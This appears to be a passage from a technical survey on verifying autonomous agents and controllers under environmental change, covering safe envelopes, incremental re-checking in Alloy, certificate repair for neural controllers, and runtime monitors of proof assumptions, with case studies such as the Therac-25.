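The envelope can be worked out by hand for the layout with walls at (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1). This layout has $9 \times 9 = 81$ possible transitions between cells, including those from a cell to itself, and 25 of them already exist. The agent can reach only (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1). Eighteen transitions lead from these three cells to the other six, and adding any one of them makes the layout unsafe, because each of the six cells is either the hazard or has a path to it. The remaining 38 transitions can all be added at once without making the layout unsafe. The envelope therefore has one member, which contains those 38.

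Only four of the 18 dangerous transitions are ordinary moves into a walled cell. Three are diagonal steps, which might represent a robot slipping past a corner, and the other 11 are longer jumps.

The envelope of the four-wall layout has 13 members. In one, the agent never leaves (1,1), and any transition between the other eight cells is allowed. In another, the agent can move among six cells but never enters (2,3), (3,2) or (3,3). The two cannot be combined, because an agent that can both leave (1,1) and get past the last walls can reach the hazard.

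In general, each inductive invariant of a layout gives one member of its envelope, which allows every transition except those that leave the invariant. Alloy can find the members without anyone listing the invariants:

```alloy
one sig Deviation { added: Cell -> Cell }
fun moves: Cell -> Cell { adj :> (Cell - Wall) }
pred tolerated[d: Cell -> Cell] {
  C33 not in C11.*(moves + d)
}
pred maximal {
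  Wall = C12 + C21 + C23 + C32
  no Deviation.added & (moves + iden)
  tolerated[Deviation.added]
  all x, y: Cell |
    x->y in moves + iden + Deviation.added
    or not tolerated[Deviation.added + x->y]
}
count maximal expect 13
```

Here `iden` is the set of steps that leave the state unchanged. The last condition requires that adding any one further transition would break safety. Testing single transitions is enough, because an agent that tolerates a larger set of additions also tolerates each transition in that set on its own.

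If the environment can change only by losing whole walls, the envelope of this layout shrinks from 13 members to two. The builder can remove either both walls next to the start or both walls next to the hazard. For the layout with all seven walls, the envelope has nine members under the same restriction, and each leaves one of the minimal sets standing.

### Computing an envelope

Trying every deviation separately is impractical even for tiny systems. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (Shih, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a machine that puts finished parts into a buffer with room for one. The system has six states and three actions, so there are $6 \times 3 \times 6 = 108$ possible transitions. Seven already exist, and a deviation can add any combination of the other 101, so there are $2^{101}$ possible deviations.

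The algorithm of Meira-Góes and colleagues begins by adding every possible transition to the environment at once. It then combines this environment with the controller and the property, so that each combined state records the environment's state, the controller's state, and how far the trace has progressed towards violating the property.

The next step is a safety game on the combined system, in which a player tries to keep the system out of error states by blocking transitions. The player may block added transitions but not original ones, because those belong to the environment the engineer already assumed. To solve the game, the algorithm starts with every combined state except the error states and repeatedly discards any state with an original transition out of the set. From every state in the remaining set $W$, the player can avoid an error forever.

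The player may have many ways to win, because it can also stay within a smaller part of $W$. The algorithm therefore applies the same discarding to every non-empty subset of $W$. If the starting state remains, the algorithm records which added transitions the player has to block to stay inside, and the other added transitions form a tolerated deviation. Finally, it removes any deviation contained in a larger one. For the layout with four walls, $W$ has six cells and 63 non-empty subsets, which yield the 13 members.

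The player's decision to allow or block an added transition can depend on what has happened before. For example, if a property lets some action happen twice but not three times, the player could allow an added transition on its first use and block it on its third. In the deviated environment, however, the transition is either always present or always absent, so the algorithm leaves it out if the player has to block it in even one combined state.

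Going through the subsets of $W$ gives a running time of

$$O\left(2^{|Q_E|\,|Q_C|\,(|Q_P|-1)}\right),$$

where $Q_E$, $Q_C$ and $Q_P$ are the states of the environment, the controller and the property, and the 1 accounts for the error state. This is exponential, but a shortcut that skips subsets of unconnected states makes a large difference in practice. Meira-Góes and colleagues ran the tool on a laptop with a limit of five minutes. Without the shortcut, every case study timed out. With it, they all finished within five seconds:

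| System | Environment states | Controller states | Members of the envelope | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, original | 5 | 21 | 4 | 4.9 s |
| Therac-25, corrected | 5 | 19 | 4 | 0.9 s |
| Therac-20 | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0.6 s |
| Voting machine | 7 | 13 | 1 | 0.5 s |
| Oyster travel card | 4 | 17 | 1 | 0.5 s |
| Pain medicine pump | 11 | 105 | 1 | 1.9 s |

Constraining the environment also helped. For the pump, it reduced $W$ from 1,396 states to 34. These are still small systems, and the results give no evidence that the method could handle an environment with thousands of states.

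### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine with a design flaw that caused overdoses, several of them fatal. It could fire an electron beam or a much more intense X-ray beam. A turntable rotated one of two components into place, and the X-ray beam was safe only when that component was the flattener. The safety property is that the flattener is in position whenever the machine fires the X-ray beam.

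The formal model of the machine combines the terminal, the turntable and the beam. The environment is the nurse, who types "x" for X-ray or "e" for electron, presses Enter, waits for the message "beam ready", and types "b" to fire. The Therac-25 is safe when the nurse follows this routine, and so is its predecessor, the Therac-20, which did not have the Therac-25's record of injuries and deaths. Ordinary verification passes both machines and so gives no reason to prefer one.

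One controller is at least as tolerant as another if every deviation the other tolerates is contained in one that it tolerates. Assuming the nurse fires the beam at most once, the Therac-20 is strictly more tolerant than the Therac-25. Both machines tolerate a nurse who presses Enter or the "up" key repeatedly, but only the Therac-20 tolerates one who types "e", perhaps presses Enter, then goes back with the "up" key and types "x".

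When a nurse switches the Therac-25 from electron to X-ray mode, the turntable needs time to rotate. The fatal flaw is that the nurse can press Enter and fire before it has finished, which gives the patient an unflattened X-ray. The Therac-20 has hardware interlocks that prevent firing until the flattener is in place, but the Therac-25's designers omitted them because they were expensive.

Meira-Góes and colleagues then corrected the flaw in software by making the terminal ignore all keys from the moment it displays "beam ready" until the turntable is in place. The tool reports that the corrected Therac-25 is exactly as tolerant as the Therac-20.

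This test used a well-known flaw and small formal models based on published accounts of the accidents. Ordinary verification would also have found the flaw if the engineer had described a nurse who changes the beam mode, but with an envelope, nobody has to anticipate that mistake. The formal model must still include the "up" key, because a deviation can only rearrange existing states and actions. A new key or a new room would require a new formal model.

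### What the other envelopes revealed

Comparing envelopes can also expose a weakness shared by two properties. In the voting machine example, a voter may walk away without confirming a vote, and a corrupt official can then change it, as happened in a US election fraud case. One property forbids the official from selecting, voting for or confirming a candidate. A weaker one forbids only confirming. The two envelopes are identical, although the weaker property should be easier to preserve. This is because any deviation that lets the official confirm a vote also lets the official select a candidate and vote. Meira-Góes and colleagues suggest asking for the password again at the confirmation step, so that a single lapse no longer lets the official do all three.

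The other two systems tolerate little. The London Oyster card example requires passengers to tap in and out with the same card, and its envelope allows no additions to the environment's behavior. The medicine pump tolerates some changes in the order of the nurse's work, but not being unplugged unexpectedly during treatment, because it must not give medicine after a power failure.

### Which deviations could really happen?

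Most deviations are physically impossible, like the 11 long jumps on the grid. Including them enlarges the computation and clutters the result. An engineer can exclude them with a constraint, but must express physical laws and mechanical limits in logic to write it.

Shih and colleagues used two language models from 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to list the transitions that a realistic fault could add. Each model received the formal models, an English description of the system, and the relevant physical laws. A conventional program then tested every combination of the listed transitions. For the machine and its buffer, GPT-5.2 listed 18 transitions, and the controller tolerates 15 of them together. One of the other three is a failed unloading, in which the controller records that a part has left the buffer when it is still there. The controller then lets in another part, and the buffer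 overflows.

People then judged by hand how many of the proposals were feasible:

| System | Possible transitions | GPT-5.2: listed | Feasible | Claude: listed | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and buffer | 108 | 18 | 16 | 26 | 14 |
| Therac-25 | 64 | 9 | 6 | 21 | 8 |
| Communication protocol | 2,048 | 16 | 10 | 168 | 60 |

The brute-force program had not finished after 24 hours on Claude's longer lists for the machine and the protocol. Impossible transitions on a list mostly waste time. Omitting a feasible one can hide a danger, because the envelope is correct for the listed transitions but gives no information about the rest. For the protocol, the two models' lists shared only five transitions, so GPT-5.2 missed at least 55 feasible ones that Claude found. Both models may have missed others, since Shih and colleagues have not yet measured how completely such lists cover the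 real possibilities.

### Learned controllers and continuous changes

Some changes vary in degree, such as a slippery floor or a motor that responds too strongly. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, represent a deviation as a list of numbers $\delta$, with $\delta_0$ for normal conditions. The controller's tolerance is the largest set of values of $\delta$ for which no run violates the requirement. In one example, a neural network steers a simulated car between two boundaries, and the numbers multiply the effect of its steering and speed commands.

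Computing the whole set is intractable because the network is a black box and the car's motion is partly random. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for the smallest change that causes a violation, since small changes are the most likely in practice. One search proposes values of $\delta$. For each value, a second search looks for a run that breaks the requirement, using a score of how close each run came to doing so. Even if no violation is found, the controller may still fail under a change the search never tried.

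Another approach measures how much an agent's behaviour changes. *A Framework to Measure the Robustness of Programs in the Unpredictable Environment* (Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini, 2023) measures the distance between the probability distributions of a system's data with and without a disturbance. If a gust of wind blows a drone off course, its program is adaptable if the drone returns to its path within a set time, and reliable if the drone never strays far. The distances are estimated from simulated runs, so the result is statistical evidence, not a proof.

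### Checking decisions under any perception

An engineer can also leave the physical environment out of the formal model and check only how the agent responds to information. This suits agents with explicit beliefs, such as those built on the belief-desire-intention architecture. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world and may be wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. A plan in such a program has a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a list of steps. For example, a rescue robot might have a plan for going to a square when it believes that square is still unchecked.

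Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, run the agent's actual program inside a model checker. Whenever the agent looks at the world, the checker tries every combination of the perceptions under consideration. Instead of requiring that nothing bad ever happens, they require that the agent never believes that something bad happens:

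$$\Box \neg bad \quad \text{becomes} \quad \Box\, \mathbf{B}_{agent} \neg bad.$$

Here $\Box$ means "always" and $\mathbf{B}$ means "believes". A result of this kind holds however the world behaves, but it covers only the agent's decisions, not their effects. Suppose the agent on the grid has a hazard detector and enters a cell only if the detector reports that the cell is clear. A checker can prove that the agent never enters a cell it believes to be hazardous, but it cannot prove that the agent stays out of (3,3), because the detector might be broken.

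To reach conclusions about the world, the engineer uses ordinary logic to combine what the model checker proves with added assumptions. Dennis and colleagues do this for a robot that searches a 3 by 3 grid for a person trapped under rubble. The model checker proves that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited all nine squares. If the robot's sensors and motors also work correctly and the person stays still, the robot finds the person. That conclusion doesn't follow if the person might move. The engineer can see exactly what the conclusion depends on, whereas assumptions built into a detailed simulation are easy to overlook.

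The method also found errors that simulation and testing had missed in a satellite control program. For example, a report of a broken thruster could arrive after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre. The program had no plan for that, so the programmers added one.

The main drawback of allowing for failures is that verification takes longer. With no thruster failures, a check of one satellite covered 33 states in 10 seconds. When one thruster could fail, the check covered 2,890 states in about seven minutes, and when any of three could fail, it covered 16,609 states in 79 minutes. For the more complicated properties, Dennis and colleagues had to limit which perceptions the agent could receive, so those results don't cover every input.

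Checking an agent against arbitrary perceptions can also cause false alarms. In a cruise control example, the checker included cases where the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time. A counterexample that relied on this would usually be unrealistic, although Dennis and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor could report it.

### Describing how the environment changes

In *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2022), Archibald, Calder and colleagues keep the belief-desire-intention agent but restrict how the environment can change. They model the environment as a nondeterministic automaton, which lists the states that may follow each state. In every cycle, the environment changes, and the agent perceives the result and then takes one step of reasoning or action. An action changes the environment but not the agent's beliefs, so the agent learns whether the action worked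 only by perceiving the environment again.

Archibald and colleagues use the example of a drone that patrols an area until it detects an object and then flies back to base. If the weather turns harsh, it should park and wait. The safety property is that the drone never returns to base in harsh weather. The first design violated it in two ways. If an object was detectable while the drone was parking, the patrol goal counted as achieved, and the drone left before the weather improved. The weather could also turn just after a detection, and the return plan didn't check for that. Archibald and colleagues changed the patrol goal so that it also required good weather, and gave the return flight its own rule for pausing. The corrected design satisfies the property. Its formal model has 282 states, compared with 167 for the original, and took 129 seconds to build instead of 54.

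The automaton rules out many of the unrealistic situations that arbitrary perceptions allow. In the drone's world, an object that has become detectable stays detectable, and harsh weather clears only after the drone has waited. The proof depends on these rules, so it covers exactly the environments that the automaton allows. It also assumes that the drone perceives the whole state correctly, so it does not cover faulty sensors, as the approach of Dennis and colleagues can.

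Both designs fail a check that the drone always finishes its mission, because there may never be an object to find, or the weather may turn harsh every time the drone is about to move. The search area could really be empty, but the weather is so unlikely to behave this way that the second case is closer to a false alarm.

An automaton can also describe temporary changes. Suppose the grid has four walls, at (1,2), (2,1), (2,3) and (3,2), and at most one is missing at any time, though not always the same one. In Alloy, an engineer can declare the walls with `var` and require `always lone (C12 + C21 + C23 + C32) - Wall`. While the wall at (1,2) is missing, the agent walks through the gap to (2,2). That wall then returns, the one at (2,3) disappears, and the agent walks through to the hazard. The layout tolerates the permanent loss of any one wall, but not a single gap that moves. An envelope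 covers a moving gap only if one of its deviations contains all the openings, and no deviation in this layout's envelope does.

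## What must be checked again after the environment changes?

A safe envelope lists in advance the changes under which a proof remains valid, but often nobody has computed one. If a wall has moved or the robot now has an arm, an engineer then has to decide which earlier results still hold. Repeating every check is always correct, but it can take a long time on a large formal model, and many of the results cannot have changed.

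### Which results survive which changes

As the first section explained, adding transitions or unsafe states cannot make an unsafe configuration safe, so removing them cannot make a safe configuration unsafe. The table shows which results still hold after each kind of change.

| Change | Example on the grid | Safe layouts | Unsafe layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes transitions | A builder adds a wall | Stay safe | Check again |
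| Adds transitions | The agent gains a new move | Check again | Stay unsafe |
| Removes and adds transitions | A builder moves a wall | Check again | Check again |
| Adds an unsafe state | A second hazard appears | Check again | Stay unsafe |
| Removes an unsafe state | One of two hazards disappears | Stay safe | Check again |
| Replaces an unsafe state | The hazard moves | Check again | Check again |

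Moving a wall may or may not make a safe layout unsafe. The layout with walls at (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1) is safe. It stays safe if a builder moves the wall at (1,3) to (1,2), but if the builder moves that wall to (2,1) instead, the agent can walk along the top row and down to the hazard.

After a layout changes, a quick test may show whether the earlier result still holds. A layout that was unsafe is still unsafe if the agent can follow the old counterexample step by step. A layout that was safe is still safe if none of the added transitions starts in a state that the agent could reach before the change. The engineer needs a new search only if the relevant test fails.

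Edits to an Alloy file can be misleading because deleting a fact makes the file shorter but usually adds traces. *Learning to Formulate* (2026), which concerns the design of AI hardware and software, states that earlier soundness results still hold if the new constraints imply the old ones and everything else is unchanged.

### Letting the agent move diagonally

Suppose the agent on the grid gets new wheels that let it also move diagonally, even between two walls that touch at a corner. This only adds transitions, so the 51 unsafe layouts stay unsafe and only the 77 safe ones need to be checked again.

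In 28 of them the centre is open. The agent can now go from (1,1) to (2,2) to (3,3) in two moves, so all 28 become unsafe. The other 49 have a wall at (2,2), but the agent can cut the corners of the grid by stepping from (1,2) to (2,3) or from (2,1) to (3,2). Such a layout stays safe only if there is a wall in at least one of (1,2) and (2,3), and in at least one of (2,1) and (3,2). Three of the four arrangements of each pair meet this condition, and the corners (1,3) and (3,1) can be anything, so

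$$3 \times 3 \times 2^2 = 36$$

layouts remain safe. The safe share of all 128 layouts falls from 60% to 28%.

AlloyMC can confirm this in the version of the grid file without time, which already contains the predicate `safe`:

```alloy
fun diag: Cell -> Cell {
  let d = C11->C22 + C12->C23 + C21->C32 + C22->C33
        + C12->C21 + C13->C22 + C22->C31 + C23->C32 |
    d + ~d
}
pred stillSafe {
  C33 not in C11.*((adj + diag) :> (Cell - Wall))
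}
pred lost   { safe and not stillSafe }
pred gained { stillSafe and not safe }

count stillSafe expect 36
count lost expect 41
count gained expect 0
```

The last command tests whether the change was correctly classified as a pure addition. If any layout had gone from unsafe to safe, the classification would have been wrong, and the engineer should not have skipped the 51 layouts.

The minimal sets of walls that make a layout safe also change. There were nine before, and now there are four, each consisting of the centre, either (1,2) or (2,3), and either (2,1) or (3,2). Walls at (1,3) and (3,1) no longer help make a layout safe.

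### Reusing earlier work in Alloy

The standard Alloy Analyzer starts from scratch whenever the file changes. Researchers have built three extensions that keep the range of values each relation took in earlier runs, the instances from those runs, or solved pieces of the Boolean formula.

*Titanium* (Bagheri and Malek, 2016) reuses the range of values found in earlier analysis to tighten Kodkod's bounds on the tuples that each relation may contain (the upper bound) and must contain (the lower bound). Once the Analyzer has found all the instances of a specification, Titanium can remove from the upper bound any tuple that appeared in none of them. After a revision, Titanium looks for relations that the revision does not affect and gives them these tighter bounds, so the solver has fewer variables to consider.

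A small example for Titanium is a specification of Java's type system. With three types, the relation "is a subtype of" has nine possible pairs. No type is its own subtype and the root type is not a subtype of any other, so only four pairs occur in the specification's 72 instances. When a revision adds program variables to the specification, Titanium keeps only those four pairs. It finds a first instance in 51 ms and every instance in 1,099 ms, compared with 275 ms and 1,574 ms for the Alloy Analyzer.

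Titanium narrows the upper bound when a revision adds constraints, and raises the lower bound when a revision removes them. The rule for removed constraints appears to be wrong. Suppose the engineer deletes a fact in the grid file that requires a wall at (2,2). All the old layouts have that wall, so the rule would put it in the lower bound, and the analysis would never consider a layout without it. Bagheri and Malek state that Titanium misses nothing within the given bounds, but they omit the proof for lack of space. For safety checks, it is prudent to reuse the bounds only when the revision adds constraints.

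Bagheri and Malek tested Titanium on 14 specifications that other researchers had published or that tools had extracted from real software. It was faster on all 14, but the gain varied widely. For a bundle of Android apps, the time fell from 674 seconds to 36, including 11 seconds to adjust the bounds. For one small class diagram, it fell only from 0.74 seconds to 0.64. On 500 randomly generated specifications, each with one to seven random edits, the average time saving was 61%. In a separate test on specifications with 20 relations, the saving was over 50% when edits affected up to 10% of the relations, but under 5% when they affected more than 40%.

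Titanium's main drawback is that it needs every instance of the original specification. AlloyMC counted 88 million instances of one messaging system, and listing them all would take far more computation than checking the revision. Titanium also can't reuse upper bounds if the user increases the scope, because the new objects can form tuples that no earlier instance contained.

*Incremental Analysis of Evolving Alloy Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents iAlloy, a tool that tries to avoid calling the solver. It computes a fingerprint of every fact, predicate and other paragraph that a command depends on, ignoring comments and spacing. If no fingerprint has changed, it skips the command. Otherwise it tests whether an instance from an earlier run satisfies the revised formula, which takes much less computation than searching for a new one. It calls the solver only if no earlier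 instance works.

The evaluation of iAlloy used 24 specifications from the Alloy distribution, each in five versions with small random edits, and 36 faulty specifications paired with their repaired versions. The number of solver runs fell by 54% in the random set and 59% in the repaired set. Time fell by less, with average speed-ups of 1.8 and 1.6 times and a best case of 7.7. One possible reason is that the skipped runs are the easy ones. In an example about processes that share resources, iAlloy halved the solver runs from 18 to 9, but the total time only fell from 103 seconds to 84.

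iAlloy can't reuse instances when a signature changes, and it gave no speed-up on five of the 24 specifications with random edits. It also has nothing to reuse for a command that has no instance, such as a `check` that passes. iAlloy can quickly confirm that an unsafe system is still unsafe by replaying an old counterexample. If an edit affects a check that used to pass, however, and no stored instance happens to violate the assertion, the solver has to do the work again.

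*Platinum* (Zheng, Bagheri and colleagues, 2020) stores solved pieces of the Boolean formula, so it can also reuse a finding that a piece has no solution. It divides the formula into slices that share no variables. It then renames the variables in each slice according to a fixed scheme, so that slices with the same structure usually become identical, and looks each slice up in its store. It sends only new slices to the solver. In a small example about customers and orders, the revised specification had 30 slices, 29 of which were already stored. Platinum found a first instance in 1 ms, compared with 27 ms for the Alloy Analyzer.

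The main test used 30 revised versions of each of four specifications, made by changing up to 10% of the relations. The reported average saving of 67% is calculated from average running times, so the slowest specification dominates it. The savings on the four specifications ranged from 17% to 82%, with a mean of 58%.

In a test closer to a changing environment, Zheng and colleagues repeatedly added or removed an app from six bundles of 20 Android apps, as a phone's owner might. The specifications extracted from the bundles describe how the apps communicate, which can create security holes. Platinum reduced analysis time by 66% on average, and by between 44% and 78% on each bundle. When the scope had grown by five, Platinum took only 3% to 8% of the Alloy Analyzer's time.

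Platinum helps less when a revision creates many new slices, or when the formula does not divide into slices. In the bounded formula for the grid, for example, the agent's position at each step depends on the walls and on its previous position, so nearly all the variables end up in one slice. Letting the agent move diagonally changes that slice.

All three tools extend Alloy 4.2, which has no `var` keyword, so an engineer would have to model time explicitly to use them on a moving agent.

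### Does the old invariant still work?

An inductive invariant is often the most useful part of an earlier proof to keep, because engineers can recheck it one step at a time. If only the transitions have changed, the invariant still holds in the initial states and still excludes the unsafe states. The engineer just has to check whether any added transition leads from a state that satisfies the invariant to one that doesn't.

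For example, the condition "the agent is neither inside a wall nor in (3,3)" proved the safety of all 32 layouts with walls in both cells next to the hazard. Once the agent can move diagonally, it can also enter (3,3) from (2,2). In the 16 layouts with a wall at (2,2), no diagonal move breaks the condition, so one test proves all 16 safe. In the other 16, the test fails because the agent can move from (2,2) to (3,3).

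A layout can fail the test and still be safe, because the step that fails the test may start in a cell the agent can't reach. For example, in the layout with walls at (1,2), (2,1), (2,3) and (3,2), the largest invariant contains every cell except (2,3), (3,2) and (3,3). If the agent has its original moves and a builder removes the wall at (2,3), an agent in (1,3) or (2,2) could then step into (2,3), so the invariant fails.

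To repair the invariant, the engineer repeatedly discards any cell from which a step leaves the set. The first round discards (1,3) and (2,2). The second round discards the walls at (1,2) and (2,1), which are next to discarded cells. The remaining cells are (1,1) and (3,1), and no step leads out of either. The repaired invariant contains the start, so the layout is still safe.

If the walls stay the same but the agent gains diagonal moves, the same procedure shows that the layout is now unsafe. The first round discards (2,2), which now leads to the hazard. Every other cell in the set is next to (2,2), so the next round discards them all, including the start, and no invariant exists.

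That conclusion depends on starting with the largest invariant. A smaller one may fail only because the agent can now reach more harmless cells, in which case it can be repaired by adding those cells. For example, if the original invariant was just "the agent is in (1,1)" and the builder removes the wall at (1,2), the agent can move further, but the walls at (2,3) and (3,2) still protect it.

Program verification tools use a similar test. According to *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026), one existing method stores a summary of what each function can do. After an edit, it checks whether the summaries of the affected functions still cover everything those functions can do. If the summaries do, verification stops.

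### Checking one rule at a time

In some systems, agents constantly join, leave and form new connections, so there is no fixed configuration to check. Becker, Beyer and colleagues studied a railway on which driverless shuttles form convoys to save energy (*Symbolic Invariant Verification for Systems with Dynamic Structural Adaptation*, 2006). The network can have any layout and any number of shuttles, so it has infinitely many possible states. But only a small number of rules change the state, and each affects just a few neighbouring shuttles and tracks.

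A graph represents each state by linking each shuttle to its track, the track it is about to enter, and any shuttle with which it is coordinating. A rule replaces one small pattern in the graph with another. A forbidden pattern is one that must never appear, such as two shuttles on the same track.

For each rule and each forbidden pattern, the method checks every way the rule could help create the pattern. It applies the rule backwards to find the situation just before. The case is harmless if that situation already contains a forbidden pattern, since the rule did not make a safe state unsafe, or if a rule with higher priority would have applied instead. Any other case is a counterexample. If there are none, the absence of forbidden patterns is an inductive invariant, so the system is safe from any starting state that contains no forbidden pattern.

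Becker and colleagues first checked only the physical rules of movement and found the expected collisions. They then added rules that make a shuttle coordinate with the one in front before it moves. These rules prevent collisions, but as on the grid, the safety property alone was not inductive, because the method would still consider an unreachable situation in which two shuttles are just about to collide. The check therefore needed another forbidden pattern, in which a shuttle is about to enter an occupied track without coordinating.

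The complete system has 19 forbidden patterns. The check took 34 minutes with ordinary data structures and 5 minutes with a symbolic encoding, on a computer that was modest by 2006 standards. For comparison, exploring all the states of one network with 15 tracks took 2 minutes for three shuttles, 7 for four and 55 for five, and was intractable for more than five. Each of these exploration results covers only one network and one starting position.

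The method checks each rule against each pattern separately, so many results remain valid after a revision. If an engineer adds a rule, only that rule needs checking against the patterns. If the engineer adds a forbidden pattern, every rule needs checking against it, but the old results still hold.

Deletions need more care. A pair may have passed only because the situation before the step contained some other forbidden pattern, so deleting that pattern can invalidate the result. Deleting a high-priority rule can also be dangerous, because a rule that it used to block may now apply. *Learning to Formulate* gives a general principle for proofs with many parts, which is to recheck every part that changed and every part that depends on a changed part. Its proof that this is sound requires the record of dependencies to be complete and to contain no cycles.

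The method has two weaknesses. Engineers have to write the extra patterns by hand, and these make up 15 of the 19 patterns, mostly simple rules like "a shuttle is on only one track". In rare cases, the method can report a counterexample that matches no actual state.

### Repairing proofs about learned controllers

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists change as a challenge for the field and calls for research on incremental verification. Recent work has made some progress on robots with neural-network controllers. The proof for these robots is often a numerical function called a certificate, which is itself a neural network. Training and verifying a new certificate after every change takes a lot of computation.

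Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, reuse a certificate when the environment has changed only in a known region. The certificate $C$ gives each state a number. It is at most 1 at the start and high in unsafe states, and it tends to fall as the robot approaches its target. A robot that starts at 1 or below has at most a $1/v$ chance of ever reaching a state with a value of $v$ or more. If the original guarantee was a probability $\rho$ of reaching the target safely, and the lowest value of $C$ in the changed region is $m \geq 1$, the new guarantee is

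$$\rho' = \min\left(\rho,\; 1 - \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

The formula in effect counts any visit to the changed region as a failure, so it can be used without knowing what happened there. In one example, a robot crosses from one room to the next in a warehouse with slippery floors, with a guaranteed success probability of 0.88. After a change in a nearby room, the guarantee falls to 0.70 without any new training. If $m$ is below 1, the old certificate guarantees nothing.

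Lutz and colleagues tested 63 combinations of task and changed room. Computing a new certificate took 15 minutes on average, and computing the new guarantee took about a thousandth as long. The method does poorly with loose certificates, which have low values in rooms that the robot rarely visits. For longer journeys through several rooms, it guaranteed an average success probability of 0.24 when the changed room was next to the target, while a slower method that refined the old certificates guaranteed 0.40. When the changed room was elsewhere, the two methods gave about equal guarantees, partly because the robot could choose another route.

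A new obstacle may require changing the certificate itself. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, work with barrier certificates. A barrier certificate $B$ is at most zero at the start and positive in every unsafe state, and each step from a safe state $x$ to its successor $x'$ satisfies

$$B(x') \leq \lambda B(x)$$

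for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A state with a value of zero or less can therefore lead only to another such state, so "$B$ is at most zero" is an inductive invariant.

When an obstacle appears, the method draws a box around it and keeps the old certificate and controller outside the box. Inside, it first adjusts only the last layer of the certificate's network, which is a fast linear calculation. If that fails, it adjusts the controller as well, and if that also fails, it retrains both inside the box. Finally, it checks that the old and new certificates are compatible wherever the system crosses the edge of the box.

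Lv and colleagues added five obstacles in sequence to each of four standard control tasks. Local repair always succeeded, whereas retraining everything usually exceeded the two-hour limit. They report that repair was 17.3 times faster when retraining succeeded, but this figure comes from only three cases, with ratios of about 22, 26 and 3.5. In two tasks the first obstacle needed local retraining, which brought the total repair time to 5 minutes in one and 16 in the other. Later repairs in those tasks took at most about a minute and a half because they could start from an already repaired certificate. In both tasks, shrinking the box to 60% of its default size made the fast repairs fail, and enlarging it to 140% made local retraining necessary.

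When the requirement changes but the neural network stays the same, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses the constraints that a solver records when it reaches a contradiction. These constraints follow from the old formula, so they remain valid if the new formula only adds conditions. If the new formula drops a condition, any constraint that depended on it may be wrong.

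Simulations can reuse earlier work too. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) searches for environments in which a system fails, moving obstacles between runs. A robot can't react to an obstacle before it senses it, so the earlier run stays valid up to that moment and only the rest must be simulated again. Finding failures therefore takes less simulation, but the search can't prove that there are none.

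## What if the change is noticed only while the agent is running?

The proof that a grid layout is safe assumes that its walls stay where they are. The Alloy file encodes this assumption by declaring `Wall` without the keyword `var`. If a builder removes a wall while the agent is moving, the file stays the same and `check` still passes, so nothing alerts the engineer that the result no longer applies to the real grid.

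Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, distinguishes between a proof and its application. A proof shows that a property follows from certain assumptions. If one of them fails, the proof remains correct, but the engineer can no longer justify applying it to the real system. Incremental re-checking can restore the justification, but someone first has to know that the environment has changed.

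A runtime monitor is a program that compares the agent's sensor readings with the proof's assumptions. Gopinath recommends that it classify each assumption as established, violated or unknown. If a camera last detected the wall at (2,2) ten minutes ago, whether the wall is still there is unknown. Inferring that an assumption holds because no violation was detected is sound only if the monitor would detect every violation.

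### Monitoring the speed of obstacles

*Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues, 2016) combines a proof with a monitor for a delivery robot. The robot drives along a lane while an obstacle approaches from the other end. It must satisfy passive safety, which means that no collision happens while the robot is moving. The property still holds if something hits the robot after it has stopped.

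They first described the robot and the obstacle in UPPAAL as timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks. The robot is idle, accelerating, driving, braking or stopped. The obstacle picks a new speed every time it moves, anywhere up to an assumed maximum. The robot brakes or changes lane if the obstacle is closer than

$$d = v_r t + v_o t + b,$$

where $v_r$ is the robot's speed, $t$ is the time it needs to brake, $v_o$ is the obstacle's assumed maximum speed, and $b$ is a buffer. The buffer is necessary because the robot learns the obstacle's position one time step late. The term $v_r t$ overestimates the braking distance, since it ignores the fact that the robot slows down as it brakes.

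In UPPAAL, the safety property requires the robot's speed to be zero whenever an obstacle is directly in front of it in the same lane. The property holds as long as real obstacles never exceed the assumed maximum speed.

Aniculaesei and colleagues then translated the automata into Python by hand, leaving out lane changes, and used the same models to build a monitor. If the monitor detects an obstacle moving faster than the assumed maximum, the robot brakes to a stop.

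In the simulation, the robot always assumed that the obstacle's maximum speed was 0.2 m/s. The researchers varied the obstacle's real maximum speed and the reaction radius, the distance within which the robot responds to a wrong assumption. When the radius was too small, the robot collided even with obstacles that kept to 0.2 m/s. When the radius was large enough, it avoided some faster obstacles but still collided with the fastest. The monitor therefore made the robot safe in more environments than the proof covered. The evidence for this extra safety comes from simulated runs with one moving obstacle, and nobody verified the translation into Python.

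### One description for the proof and the monitor

In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) generate the environment model and the monitor from a single description. Their example is a cruise control agent that perceives whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, and whether the driver is braking or accelerating. The property is that once the car has believed it is safe to accelerate, at every moment from then on it is either braking or will later believe again that it is safe.

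When the model checker tried every combination of perceptions, the proof took 949 states and almost 19 minutes. Ferrando and colleagues then assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, which reduced the proof to 355 states and less than five minutes.

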